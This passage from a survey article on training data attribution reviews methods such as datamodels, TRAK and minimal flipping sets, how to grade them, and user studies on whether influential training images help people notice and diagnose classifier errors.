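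| Change | Images needed | Score after the same change to random images |
|---|---|---|
| Add cows on sand | 40 | −0.09 |
| Swap the labels of images with matching backgrounds | 127 | −0.08 |
| Mask the background of images where it matches | 130 | −0.03 |
| Remove images with matching backgrounds | 543 | −0.20 |

All four changes correct the error and none of the controls does, so the explanation passes the test. But the masking control comes close to correcting it. Nine in ten images follow the pattern, so random masking mostly hits the same images, and about two thirds of the improvement does not depend on choosing them well. Without this control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the choice of images.

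Removing those images and retraining shows whether the error depended on them, given everything else in the training set. Removal also shrinks the dataset and can upset the balance between classes, so a good control removes the same number of other images from the same classes.

If relabelling training images removes an error, that doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. In the table, the error disappears even though all 127 new labels are wrong.

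Masking keeps the image and its label and changes only the suspected region, so it is the best way to separate the effect of a background from that of the animal in front of it. But the mask can become a new shortcut if it appears mostly on one class.

Only adding images can directly test the explanation that a kind of image is missing from the training data. This test is also the easiest to pass, because adding more examples of whatever the model gets wrong usually helps. Adding 40 camels on grass would work just as well here, so an improvement doesn't show which kind of image was missing.

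### Learning from many retrained models

These tests require already having a guess about which training examples caused the error. Another approach is to train many models on different versions of the data and then work out which examples the prediction depends on.

Kabra and colleagues did this in 2015 for boosting, which combines many simple rules into one classifier. As described at the start, they define the influence J of a training example by giving it each of two labels in turn. J is the probability that the test example gets the positive label when the training example has it, minus that probability when the training example has the negative label. Measuring this directly takes new training runs for every example. Instead, they train a set of classifiers on random resamples of the training data and measure how often these give the two examples different labels:

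share of classifiers that disagree ≈ ½ × (1 − J)

J is about 0.8 if the classifiers disagree about a training image and the test image 10% of the time, and zero if they disagree half the time, as they would about two unrelated images. A fast approximation to the resampling took 22 seconds to prepare a training set of 11,407 examples and 2 seconds to compare one example with 1,000 others.

They then changed the labels of the neighbours this method had selected. This changed the prediction much more than relabelling random examples or the examples with the most similar features did, so the method passed the kind of controlled test described above.

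If the training examples that most influenced an error have inconsistent labels, the labels are probably the cause. If no example has much influence, the training set probably lacks anything like the test image. If many correctly labelled examples of both classes have influence, the features may be unable to separate the classes, and more data won't help much.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, applied the idea to neural networks on a much larger scale. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, which was feasible because each took only 17 seconds. For every test image they recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin is an error. They then fitted a formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from nothing but the list of training images included:

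predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θ_i over the training images i in the subset

Each test image has its own weights θ_i, fitted by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

This success is surprising because there is no obvious reason why training a deep network should produce a result that is a simple sum. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. Pooling easy and hard test images raises that figure, but the relation also held for individual images. A harder test removed between 10 and 1,280 training images picked out by several attribution methods, rather than a random half. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was still 0.98.

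Few people can train 300,000 networks to explain an error. TRAK, by Park and colleagues, needs far fewer because it uses gradients as well as retraining. It treats the network as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, and compresses each image's gradient of the margin into a few thousand numbers φ by random projection. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple linear classifier for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out formula. TRAK uses a simplified version:

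score of z = φ_test · (sum of φ_i·φ_iᵀ over the training images)⁻¹ · φ_z × (1 − p_z)

Here p_z is the probability the network gives to the correct label of z, so images it already fits well get low scores. The formula is close to an influence function. The main practical difference is that TRAK averages the formula's two parts over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and then sets small scores to zero.

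### Grading the scores

Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score, now a common way to grade attribution methods. It measures how well a method's scores predict the outcome of retraining on random parts of the training set. Suppose there are four training images, and for one test image a method gives them the scores A = 2, B = 1, C = −1 and D = −3, where positive means helpful. We retrain on four different pairs:

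| Images kept | Sum of their scores | Average margin after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 1 | 1.2 |
| B and D | −2 | −0.3 |
| C and D | −4 | −0.8 |

The method gets the order right except for the top two pairs. The linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the last two columns, is 0.8. For the real score, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the training set and averaged the correlation over 2,000 test images.

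On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored up to about 0.36. Using 20 checkpoints from each of five training runs, instead of 100 separate runs, lowered the score only from 0.355 to 0.329. TRAK was clearly better than the other fast methods in the comparison, but 0.36 is a weak correlation. Its scores for individual training images also had a low rank correlation with the datamodel weights (0.26), although TracIn (0.00) and influence functions (0.03) did far worse.

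The linear datamodeling score has three limitations. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten doesn't change it, so a method can do perfectly on it and still be badly wrong about how many images someone would need to remove. It also tests the removal of a random half of the data, whereas an explanation usually concerns a small and very unusual group. Finally, it averages over all test images, most of which the network classifies correctly.

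### The smallest change that flips a prediction

An explanation is more convincing if it needs only a few images, which suggests looking for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes the classifier's answer. If the examples' effects simply add up, this set can be found by adding examples in order of score, largest first, until their total is enough to change the answer. Otherwise, finding the smallest set requires searching through combinations, and there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose ten images from 50,000.

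Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, first use influence functions to find a set of training examples whose removal should flip a prediction. They then re-estimate the effects to find a smaller set within the first. They tested this on text, with logistic regression. For film reviews described by their word counts, re-estimating reduced the average set from 247 examples to 151. The method found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and retraining without those examples flipped essentially all of these predictions. For essay grades, it found a set for only about one essay in ten. For tweets described by a language model's features, it found a set 90% of the time, but retraining confirmed the flip for only 68% of all the tweets.

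The best figures for images come from Ilyas and colleagues, who used datamodels to choose which training images to remove for each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, then checked the result by retraining. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to cause an error. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best of the other methods needed to remove more than 600 to reach the same fraction. Choosing the images using TRAK with 100 networks worked about as well as using datamodels from 50,000 networks.

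Relabelling images affects a prediction more than removing them, as in the cow-and-camel table, because a relabelled image trains the network towards a different label. Mislabelling 35 chosen images was enough to flip half of the CIFAR-10 predictions. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that, for two-class models with a convex loss, relabelling less than 2% of the training set could always flip a prediction.

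A set can be small even if none of its examples is faulty. Its size is roughly the prediction's distance from the decision threshold divided by the effect of each example. The set is therefore small if the prediction was near the threshold, or if the model has seen few examples of that kind and each has a large effect. Either condition makes the prediction fragile, even when every label is correct. The examples in the CIFAR-10 sets are mostly helpful, since removing them makes a correct prediction wrong.

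One of the film reviews shows this for an actual error. The test review praised a film for rising above its sex, drugs and show tunes, but the model classified it as negative. Removing a single training review would have reversed the classification. That review was correctly labeled negative. It complained about a film that mixed sex, drugs, psychology and philosophy, and only shared some words with the test review.

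Small sets sometimes indicate bad labels. In the relabelling study, the size of the set was closely related to the share of wrong labels in the training data. The size also provides information that the model's confidence doesn't. Yang and colleagues found confident predictions that would flip if a small number of examples were removed. But they caution that removing any one of several quite different sets may flip the same prediction, so finding one such set doesn't show that it is the only cause. In the cow-and-camel model, removing any 543 of the 900 images with matching backgrounds would flip the prediction.

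### Near-duplicates and groups

Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly only because the training set contains two copies of a very similar image, and either copy is enough. Leave-one-out retraining then misses their effect, as described earlier. Such cases are common enough to matter. Ilyas and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 test images next to the training images with the largest datamodel weights. For roughly 10% of the test images, most annotators saw the same scene in both.

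When the training data contains two copies of an image, training on random subsets helps because some subsets contain neither copy. If each subset is a random half of the training data, a datamodel assigns each copy half of their total effect. It then correctly predicts the effect of removing both copies, but its prediction for removing only one is wrong.

The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. Suppose there are five copies of an image, any one of which is enough to produce the effect. A random half of the data lacks all five only about 3% of the time, so the effect of removing them rarely shows, and the five weights add up to 31% of it. With random tenths of the data, all five are missing 59% of the time, and the weights add up to more than three times the true effect. These figures ignore the penalty in the fit. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar dependence in practice when,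 for one test image, datamodels fitted on tenths found a set of near-duplicates that those fitted on halves had missed. They suggest that small subsets are better for finding large groups of related images, and large subsets for finding the few images on which an unusual prediction depends.

When a broad pattern causes an error, the only reliable way to learn the effect of a group of training examples is to change the whole group and retrain. Adding up scores can overestimate or underestimate that effect. Even in the cow-and-camel model, it gave an estimate of 36 extra cows when 40 were needed.

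### When another random start changes the answer

Retraining on the same data can also make an error disappear. The random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the images, and Park and colleagues point out that the training data can't explain differences that come only from the seed.

If a network trained on the full dataset misclassifies the sheep on a leash in 60% of runs, retraining once after an irrelevant change to the data will seem to correct the error 40% of the time. A fair test compares error rates over many runs. Showing that a drop from 60% to 30% isn't due to chance takes roughly 40 runs with each training set.

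Using the same seed with and without the change removes some of the noise, but measuring the effect of a single example still takes a lot of compute. *LoRIF* (2026) includes a careful check of this kind for a small language model, GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, it compares a model trained on all the data with 50 models, each trained with a different example removed. Measuring the effects of these 50 examples took 2,550 training runs, on a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

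Because training is random, a dataset determines a distribution of possible models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The change could be in the average output, in how much the output varies between runs, or in the overall shape of the distribution.

A training example can change how often an error happens without changing the average margin, by changing how much the margin varies between training runs. If the margin averages +1 with a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of runs get the image wrong (assuming a normal distribution). If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 2% do. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the method identified training examples whose removal would reduce the variation but hardly affect the average, and retraining without them confirmed this. The linear datamodeling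 score would miss such examples because it compares only averages.

*f-INE* (2025) uses a statistical test to define influence. An example is influential if removing it changes the distribution of gradient similarities enough that the test can tell the new distribution from the original. The method's scores varied less between training runs than those from methods that ignore randomness in training.

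### Convincing lists and manipulated scores

Because retraining takes so much computation, people often judge an attribution method by whether its top-ranked images look right. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, tested how reliable that is, using image generators instead of classifiers. For each of 20 generated pictures, they selected the 2% of training images that each method ranked as most influential. They removed all of these, retrained the generator, produced the pictures again from the same random noise, and checked whether the pictures had changed more than after random removal. A result of 0.5 means no difference from random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

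The methods' top results looked similar. For a picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including two that only compare images and use no information about the generator. On CIFAR-10, those two scored 0.61 and 0.63, while the three best methods scored 0.84 to 0.87. The least plausible list for a picture of a car, which included boats, aircraft and a dog, came from a method that scored 0.67, so that method was at least as good as the two image-comparison methods, whose lists looked right.

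The gap was much smaller on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, where the better of the two similarity methods scored 0.73 and the best method 0.78. The similarity methods tended to choose the same images for several pictures, so they removed fewer images in total, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a plausible-looking list of images is not good evidence that removing them would change anything.

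Park and colleagues also found that the training examples that look most relevant are not always the ones that matter most. In a test of which training texts taught a language model a fact, removing the texts that state the fact reduced accuracy by 12%, while removing the texts chosen by TRAK reduced it by 34%. The model may have combined other facts or learned from similarly worded sentences. In a model trained to match pictures with captions, removing the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for a given pair weakened the match about three times as much as removing the 400 most similar examples.

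Attribution scores can also mislead because someone has manipulated them. In distributed training, several organisations train one model without sharing their data, and attribution scores may determine who gets paid or who stays in the project. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single participant can substantially inflate its own score. The model's accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy is not enough to detect the manipulation. Most honest participants' scores fell, and defences that look for unusual updates did not catch the attack. These scores measure contributions to the whole model, not to one error, but the result is a reason to be careful when the people who supply the data have a stake in the explanation.

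### From diagnosis to repair

Most of the large experiments above turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Correcting an error is probably harder, because the images needed to correct it may not be in the training set, whereas a correct prediction often depends on a few supportive images that can be removed. In the cow-and-camel model, adding 40 new images has the same effect as removing 543 existing ones.

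A repair should also work on images other than the one that prompted it. Enough changes to the training data will flip almost any single prediction, so a useful test compares accuracy on new images of the same kind after the repair with accuracy after an equally large random change.

Kabra and colleagues built their method into an interactive program for training classifiers of animal behaviour, where a user can select a mistake and immediately see the training examples behind it. They report that a user found and removed inconsistent labels this way, and that the classifier then did much better on new data.

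Collecting targeted data has produced the clearest measured gains. In experiments by Farid and colleagues, adding about 25 pictures of a problem case, such as young eagles, reduced the error rate on similar pictures by up to 40%. They identified the problem cases with an image generator rather than from the training set, so the experiments show that targeted data works, but not that attribution is needed to choose it.

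Ilyas and colleagues came closer to using attribution to repair a model. They also fitted a datamodel for every training image, then looked for directions in which the datamodels' weights vary together and placed the test images along those directions. The group of images at each end of a direction often shares a visible feature, such as a similar pose and colouring. When the researchers removed the training images that mattered most for a direction and retrained, accuracy rose significantly for the group at one end but fell significantly for the group at the other. The same training images had been helping one group and harming the other, much as training images of cows on grass help the model with other cows on grass and harm it on cows on sand.

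## Whether training examples help people understand errors

Even if retraining confirms that certain training images contributed to an error, a person still has to draw a conclusion from them. The images might help people notice that a prediction is wrong, understand why, or decide what to change. Someone who uses an app to identify birds mainly needs to notice errors, because they don't know the right answer. A developer with a well-labelled test set already knows which predictions are wrong and needs to know why and what to change.

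Most user studies measure only whether people notice errors. They also tend to show participants nearest-neighbour training examples, which may have had no effect on the prediction.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people pictures, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants saw only this information, while others also saw a saliency map or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. About half of the participants judged ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breeds. One type of map came from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

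The study's appendix gives these results for ordinary photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong:

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet: errors noticed | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | Dogs: errors noticed | Dogs: correct labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.80% | 85.62% | 41.71% | 75.14% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.38% | 89.14% | 39.47% | 77.85% |
| ExtremalPerturb | 60.31% | 86.67% | 32.48% | 79.03% |
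| Map of the most prominent object | 60.42% | 83.77% | 46.18% | 71.17% |
| Three nearest training images | 63.33% | 89.28% | 33.01% | 79.56% |

On ImageNet, people who saw the nearest training images noticed the most errors, but only 2.5 percentage points more than people who saw no explanation. Each group made only about 300 judgements of misclassified photographs, so this difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers included pictures they had altered to fool the classifier, people's overall accuracy was 76.1% with training images, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no explanation. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage over Grad-CAM, but not over no explanation.

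Before each question, all participants saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The study therefore measures how much the nearest training images help beyond random ones, which may be less than the full benefit of seeing examples.

On dog breeds, people's overall accuracy fell from 61.7% with no explanation to 57.2% with training images and 56.7% with ExtremalPerturb. Both drops were significant, while Grad-CAM made little difference. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier usually confuses breeds that look almost the same. If it labels an Eskimo dog "malamute", three training images of similar malamutes seem to confirm the label. By contrast, when the classifier labelled an ImageNet photo of a bee-eater "lorikeet", the training images showed the blue and orange pattern of lorikeets, which the bee-eater lacked.

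People noticed the most errors on dog images when they saw the map made without using the classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen attribute this to the map's poor quality, which made people reject more labels, including correct ones. So an explanation can raise the share of errors people notice just by making them more suspicious of the labels.

They also estimated the results for a realistic mix of dog photographs, most of which the classifier gets right. People with training images did best, with 82.9% accuracy compared with 76.5% for people with no explanation. But the study's figures imply that people with training images would notice only 29% of the errors in this mix, compared with 37% for people with no explanation. The training images improved overall accuracy because people accepted more of the correct labels.

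A smaller test on ImageNet involved 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. With so few people, this difference may reflect who was in each group.

### Matching parts and rival classes

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) uses classifiers that label a picture by comparing it with training images. The simplest gives the most common label among the picture's 20 nearest neighbours. Another, CHM-Corr, takes the 50 nearest neighbours, reranks them by how well their five best-matching patches fit the picture, and gives the most common label among the top 20. Its explanation shows up to five training images with the matching patches marked. These patches help determine the label, whereas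 the part-matching algorithms described earlier explain a separate network after it has made its prediction.

About 60 people tested each type of explanation on ImageNet, and about 60 tested each type on a dataset of 200 bird species. As before, they had to say whether each label was correct. On birds, people rejected 53.45% of wrong labels when they saw matching patches, 41.22% when they saw no explanation, and 33.22% when they saw plain nearest neighbours. They accepted 86% of correct labels with matching patches and 90% with no explanation.

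These groups judged the predictions of different classifiers, so they also saw different pictures. A fairer comparison used CHM-Corr's training images with and without the marks. Overall accuracy on birds was 69.7% with the marks and 65.7% without them, so the marks themselves seem to help.

The researchers suggest that people became doubtful when a mark fell on the background. If so, they may have learned something about why the classifier was wrong, but the study only measured whether they rejected the label.

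On ImageNet, the marks made no significant difference. People who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8–78.9% for the other groups. They were again judging a different classifier, so this doesn't prove that the explanations made people less accurate.

Neighbours from the predicted class show only what that class looks like, so people may not see how similar another class is. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead showed one training image from each of the five classes that the classifier considered most probable. In a test on birds, the 27 people who saw these images rejected 49.31% of wrong labels, compared with 22.28% for the 33 people who saw only images from the predicted class. But the first group also accepted fewer correct labels, 79.78% compared with 90.99%.

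The test contained equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, but in normal use this classifier is right 88.59% of the time. If people judged labels the same way in normal use, they would be right about 76% of the time when shown images from several classes and 83% when shown images from one. Accepting every label would be more accurate than either. Showing images from several classes is therefore most useful when missing an error is much worse than rejecting a correct label.

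### What highlighting changed

Kenny and colleagues tested one of their part-matching algorithms with 163 people. Each participant saw 24 misclassified pictures and eight correctly classified ones. Every picture came with a nearest training image, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. Boxes marked the matching parts for half of the misclassified pictures.

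The paper's main significant result comes from comparing two sets of pictures that both had boxes. People rated one set as more correct in general, so the result is weak evidence about the boxes. A follow-up analysis covered the four pictures in that set whose labels were wrong but plausible. Their average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

In one example, the classifier labelled a pot pie decorated with lemons "lemon". The boxes drew attention to the lemon, so people could see that the label was partly right. This is useful information, but the effect was only a fifth of a point and came from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the ratings. They report no such effect for clear errors. Since every participant saw a training image, the study can't show whether the training image itself helped. Participants rated how correct a label seemed, but were not asked what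 caused the error or how to fix it.

### Predicting the classifier's mistakes

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its mistakes. Predicting mistakes is a better test of understanding than noticing them, though people can predict a mistake without knowing its cause.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that people expect a classifier to label images as they would. Its method, Bayesian Teaching, selects examples by modelling what a learner would infer from them. Whole example images helped people predict the classifier's correct answers for unfamiliar categories, while saliency maps helped them detect errors in familiar ones.

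Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, used the same method with unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Explanations helped people predict the mistakes, mainly because of the saliency maps. Shen and Huang found the opposite when people had to guess the classifier's wrong label from five options, so the value of saliency maps seems to depend on the task, the pictures or the type of map.

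In *Won’t you see my neighbor?*, participants were better at predicting whether a classifier would label a picture correctly when they could see its nearest neighbours, the images closest to it in the network's learned features. But in some cases they became worse at identifying the picture themselves, particularly when the neighbours included images from the wrong class. This could be a problem if the same person has to both predict the classifier's answer and check it.

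### Reading the wrong cause into an image

People can easily mistake a training image for an explanation, even when its influence score is accurate. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that such an image shows something that shaped how the model represents the input, but not what the representation is. People use their own assumptions to infer the rest.

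In their example, a classifier decides whether an animal is a carnivore. It correctly labels a cat "carnivore", and the explanation is an influential training image of a tiger. One person might conclude that the classifier recognises the cat family, another that it relies on striped fur. Both conclusions fit the tiger, but only the second suggests that the classifier would mislabel a zebra as a carnivore.

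Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a lion "non-carnivore" and the explanation is the same tiger. An influence score compares training with and without the tiger image. A person may instead compare the tiger with the lion, ask why the classifier got only the tiger right, and conclude that the lion's lack of stripes caused the error. The person may therefore have both the wrong comparison and the wrong feature in mind.

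Stating whether the tiger was helpful or harmful would remove some of this ambiguity. If it was helpful, it did not cause the error. If it was harmful despite its correct label, the classifier may have learned to rely on something that tigers have and lions lack, just as training images of cows on grass are harmful for classifying a cow on sand. People could then reasonably guess that the classifier relied on the stripes or on the jungle behind the tiger.

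People could make the same mistake with the misclassified sheep from Bacha and George. Someone who sees the harmful training image of a dalmatian could attribute the error to the dog's spots, pale coat or pose.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting people test their guesses on further examples. For the lion, this could mean adding stripes to the picture and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. They consider an explanation successful if the person's understanding doesn't conflict with what the model does next. But a wrong idea can survive a few such checks, and a developer who acts on it may collect the wrong pictures. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often people make these mistakes.

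The user study by Adebayo and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to testing whether people know why a model fails, because the researchers planted the cause. Influential training images didn't help participants tell the biased model from the normal one. The ratings don't directly measure whether participants identified the cause, but participants also had to explain their ratings, and comparing those explanations with the planted signal would be a more direct test.

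### What practitioners want

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who built models spent much of their time checking and correcting data, and several considered bad data a main cause of errors. Those who only used finished systems generally had little interest in the training data, or no time to look into it.

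The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience developing models. Participants used a mock-up of a debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit scoring system. For one error from each system, they chose the information that would best help them understand the error. They could see the effect of removing training examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times as much weight. They also chose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, up to ten.

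In 64% of cases, participants chose to see ten examples, and nobody chose one or two. Participants said a group gives a better overview of the error and helps them check their idea of the cause. Some also wanted to group similar test errors. Since ten was the maximum, we can't tell from the survey whether they would have preferred more.

Participants had no clear favourite among the three changes. They chose extra weight in 39% of cases, removal in 38% and new labels in 23%. Their choice often depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, people who thought the training set lacked variety often wanted to collect new data. The tool could not show the effect of adding new images, so the researchers used extra weight as a substitute.

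Much research on attribution estimates how removing a single training example changes the loss, and no participant chose that combination. This fits the earlier evidence that many errors come from patterns or gaps in the data. But the survey measured preferences, and people may prefer information that doesn't help them. Some participants tried all the settings and chose the one that improved performance most. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts, so the sample may not be representative.

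### Describing the dataset to end users

People who only use a system may find a summary of its training data more useful than individual images. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, gave 27 people descriptions of the training data for several fictional systems. The descriptions covered how the data was collected, which demographic groups it included, its recommended uses and its possible problems.

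Participants trusted a system more and considered it fairer when the description showed balanced data without errors than when it revealed problems. Almost all found the descriptions easy to understand, although the machine learning experts among them expected other people to struggle. Participants particularly liked the demographic information because they felt it helped them identify biases.

People can reasonably trust a system less if its training data has known problems, but the study didn't test whether they trusted accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, or whether they could explain any particular error. A description of the training data can also be reassuring and still omit the cause of an error. The cow-and-camel training set contains as many cows as camels, so it would look balanced unless the description also mentioned the backgrounds.

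### Diagnosis and repair

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether training examples help people find the cause of a classifier's error or correct it. Several recent papers come close, but they test something else:

- *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners to find error groups with a new tool and its predecessor. All four preferred the new one, but the study recorded their ratings, not whether they repaired anything.
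- In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six graduate students marked concepts that they thought a model should not use. This is a form of diagnosis, but they judged concepts instead of training examples.
- Yao and colleagues (2026) do trace errors to training examples, but they don't measure whether this helps users.

*From Attribution to Action* (2026) measures diagnosis and repair separately, recording whether participants recognised the problem, identified the responsible component and corrected the prediction. However, participants adjusted components inside a model and did not use training examples. The error was caused by misleading text in the picture in one task and by gender bias in the other.

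Every participant corrected the prediction in both tasks, but one took four attempts to correct the error caused by the text and did so without recognising the problem or finding the component. People can therefore fix a prediction by trial and error without knowing why it was wrong, so a study of training examples would also need to measure correction and understanding separately.

The best example of repair with training examples is still the interactive program that Kabra and colleagues described in 2015. A user found and removed inconsistent labels with it. In a controlled study, researchers could plant a known fault in a training set, then show some developers influential images, others random images from the same classes, and the rest no images. They could then check whether the developers identify the fault and whether their proposed changes reduce similar errors after retraining.
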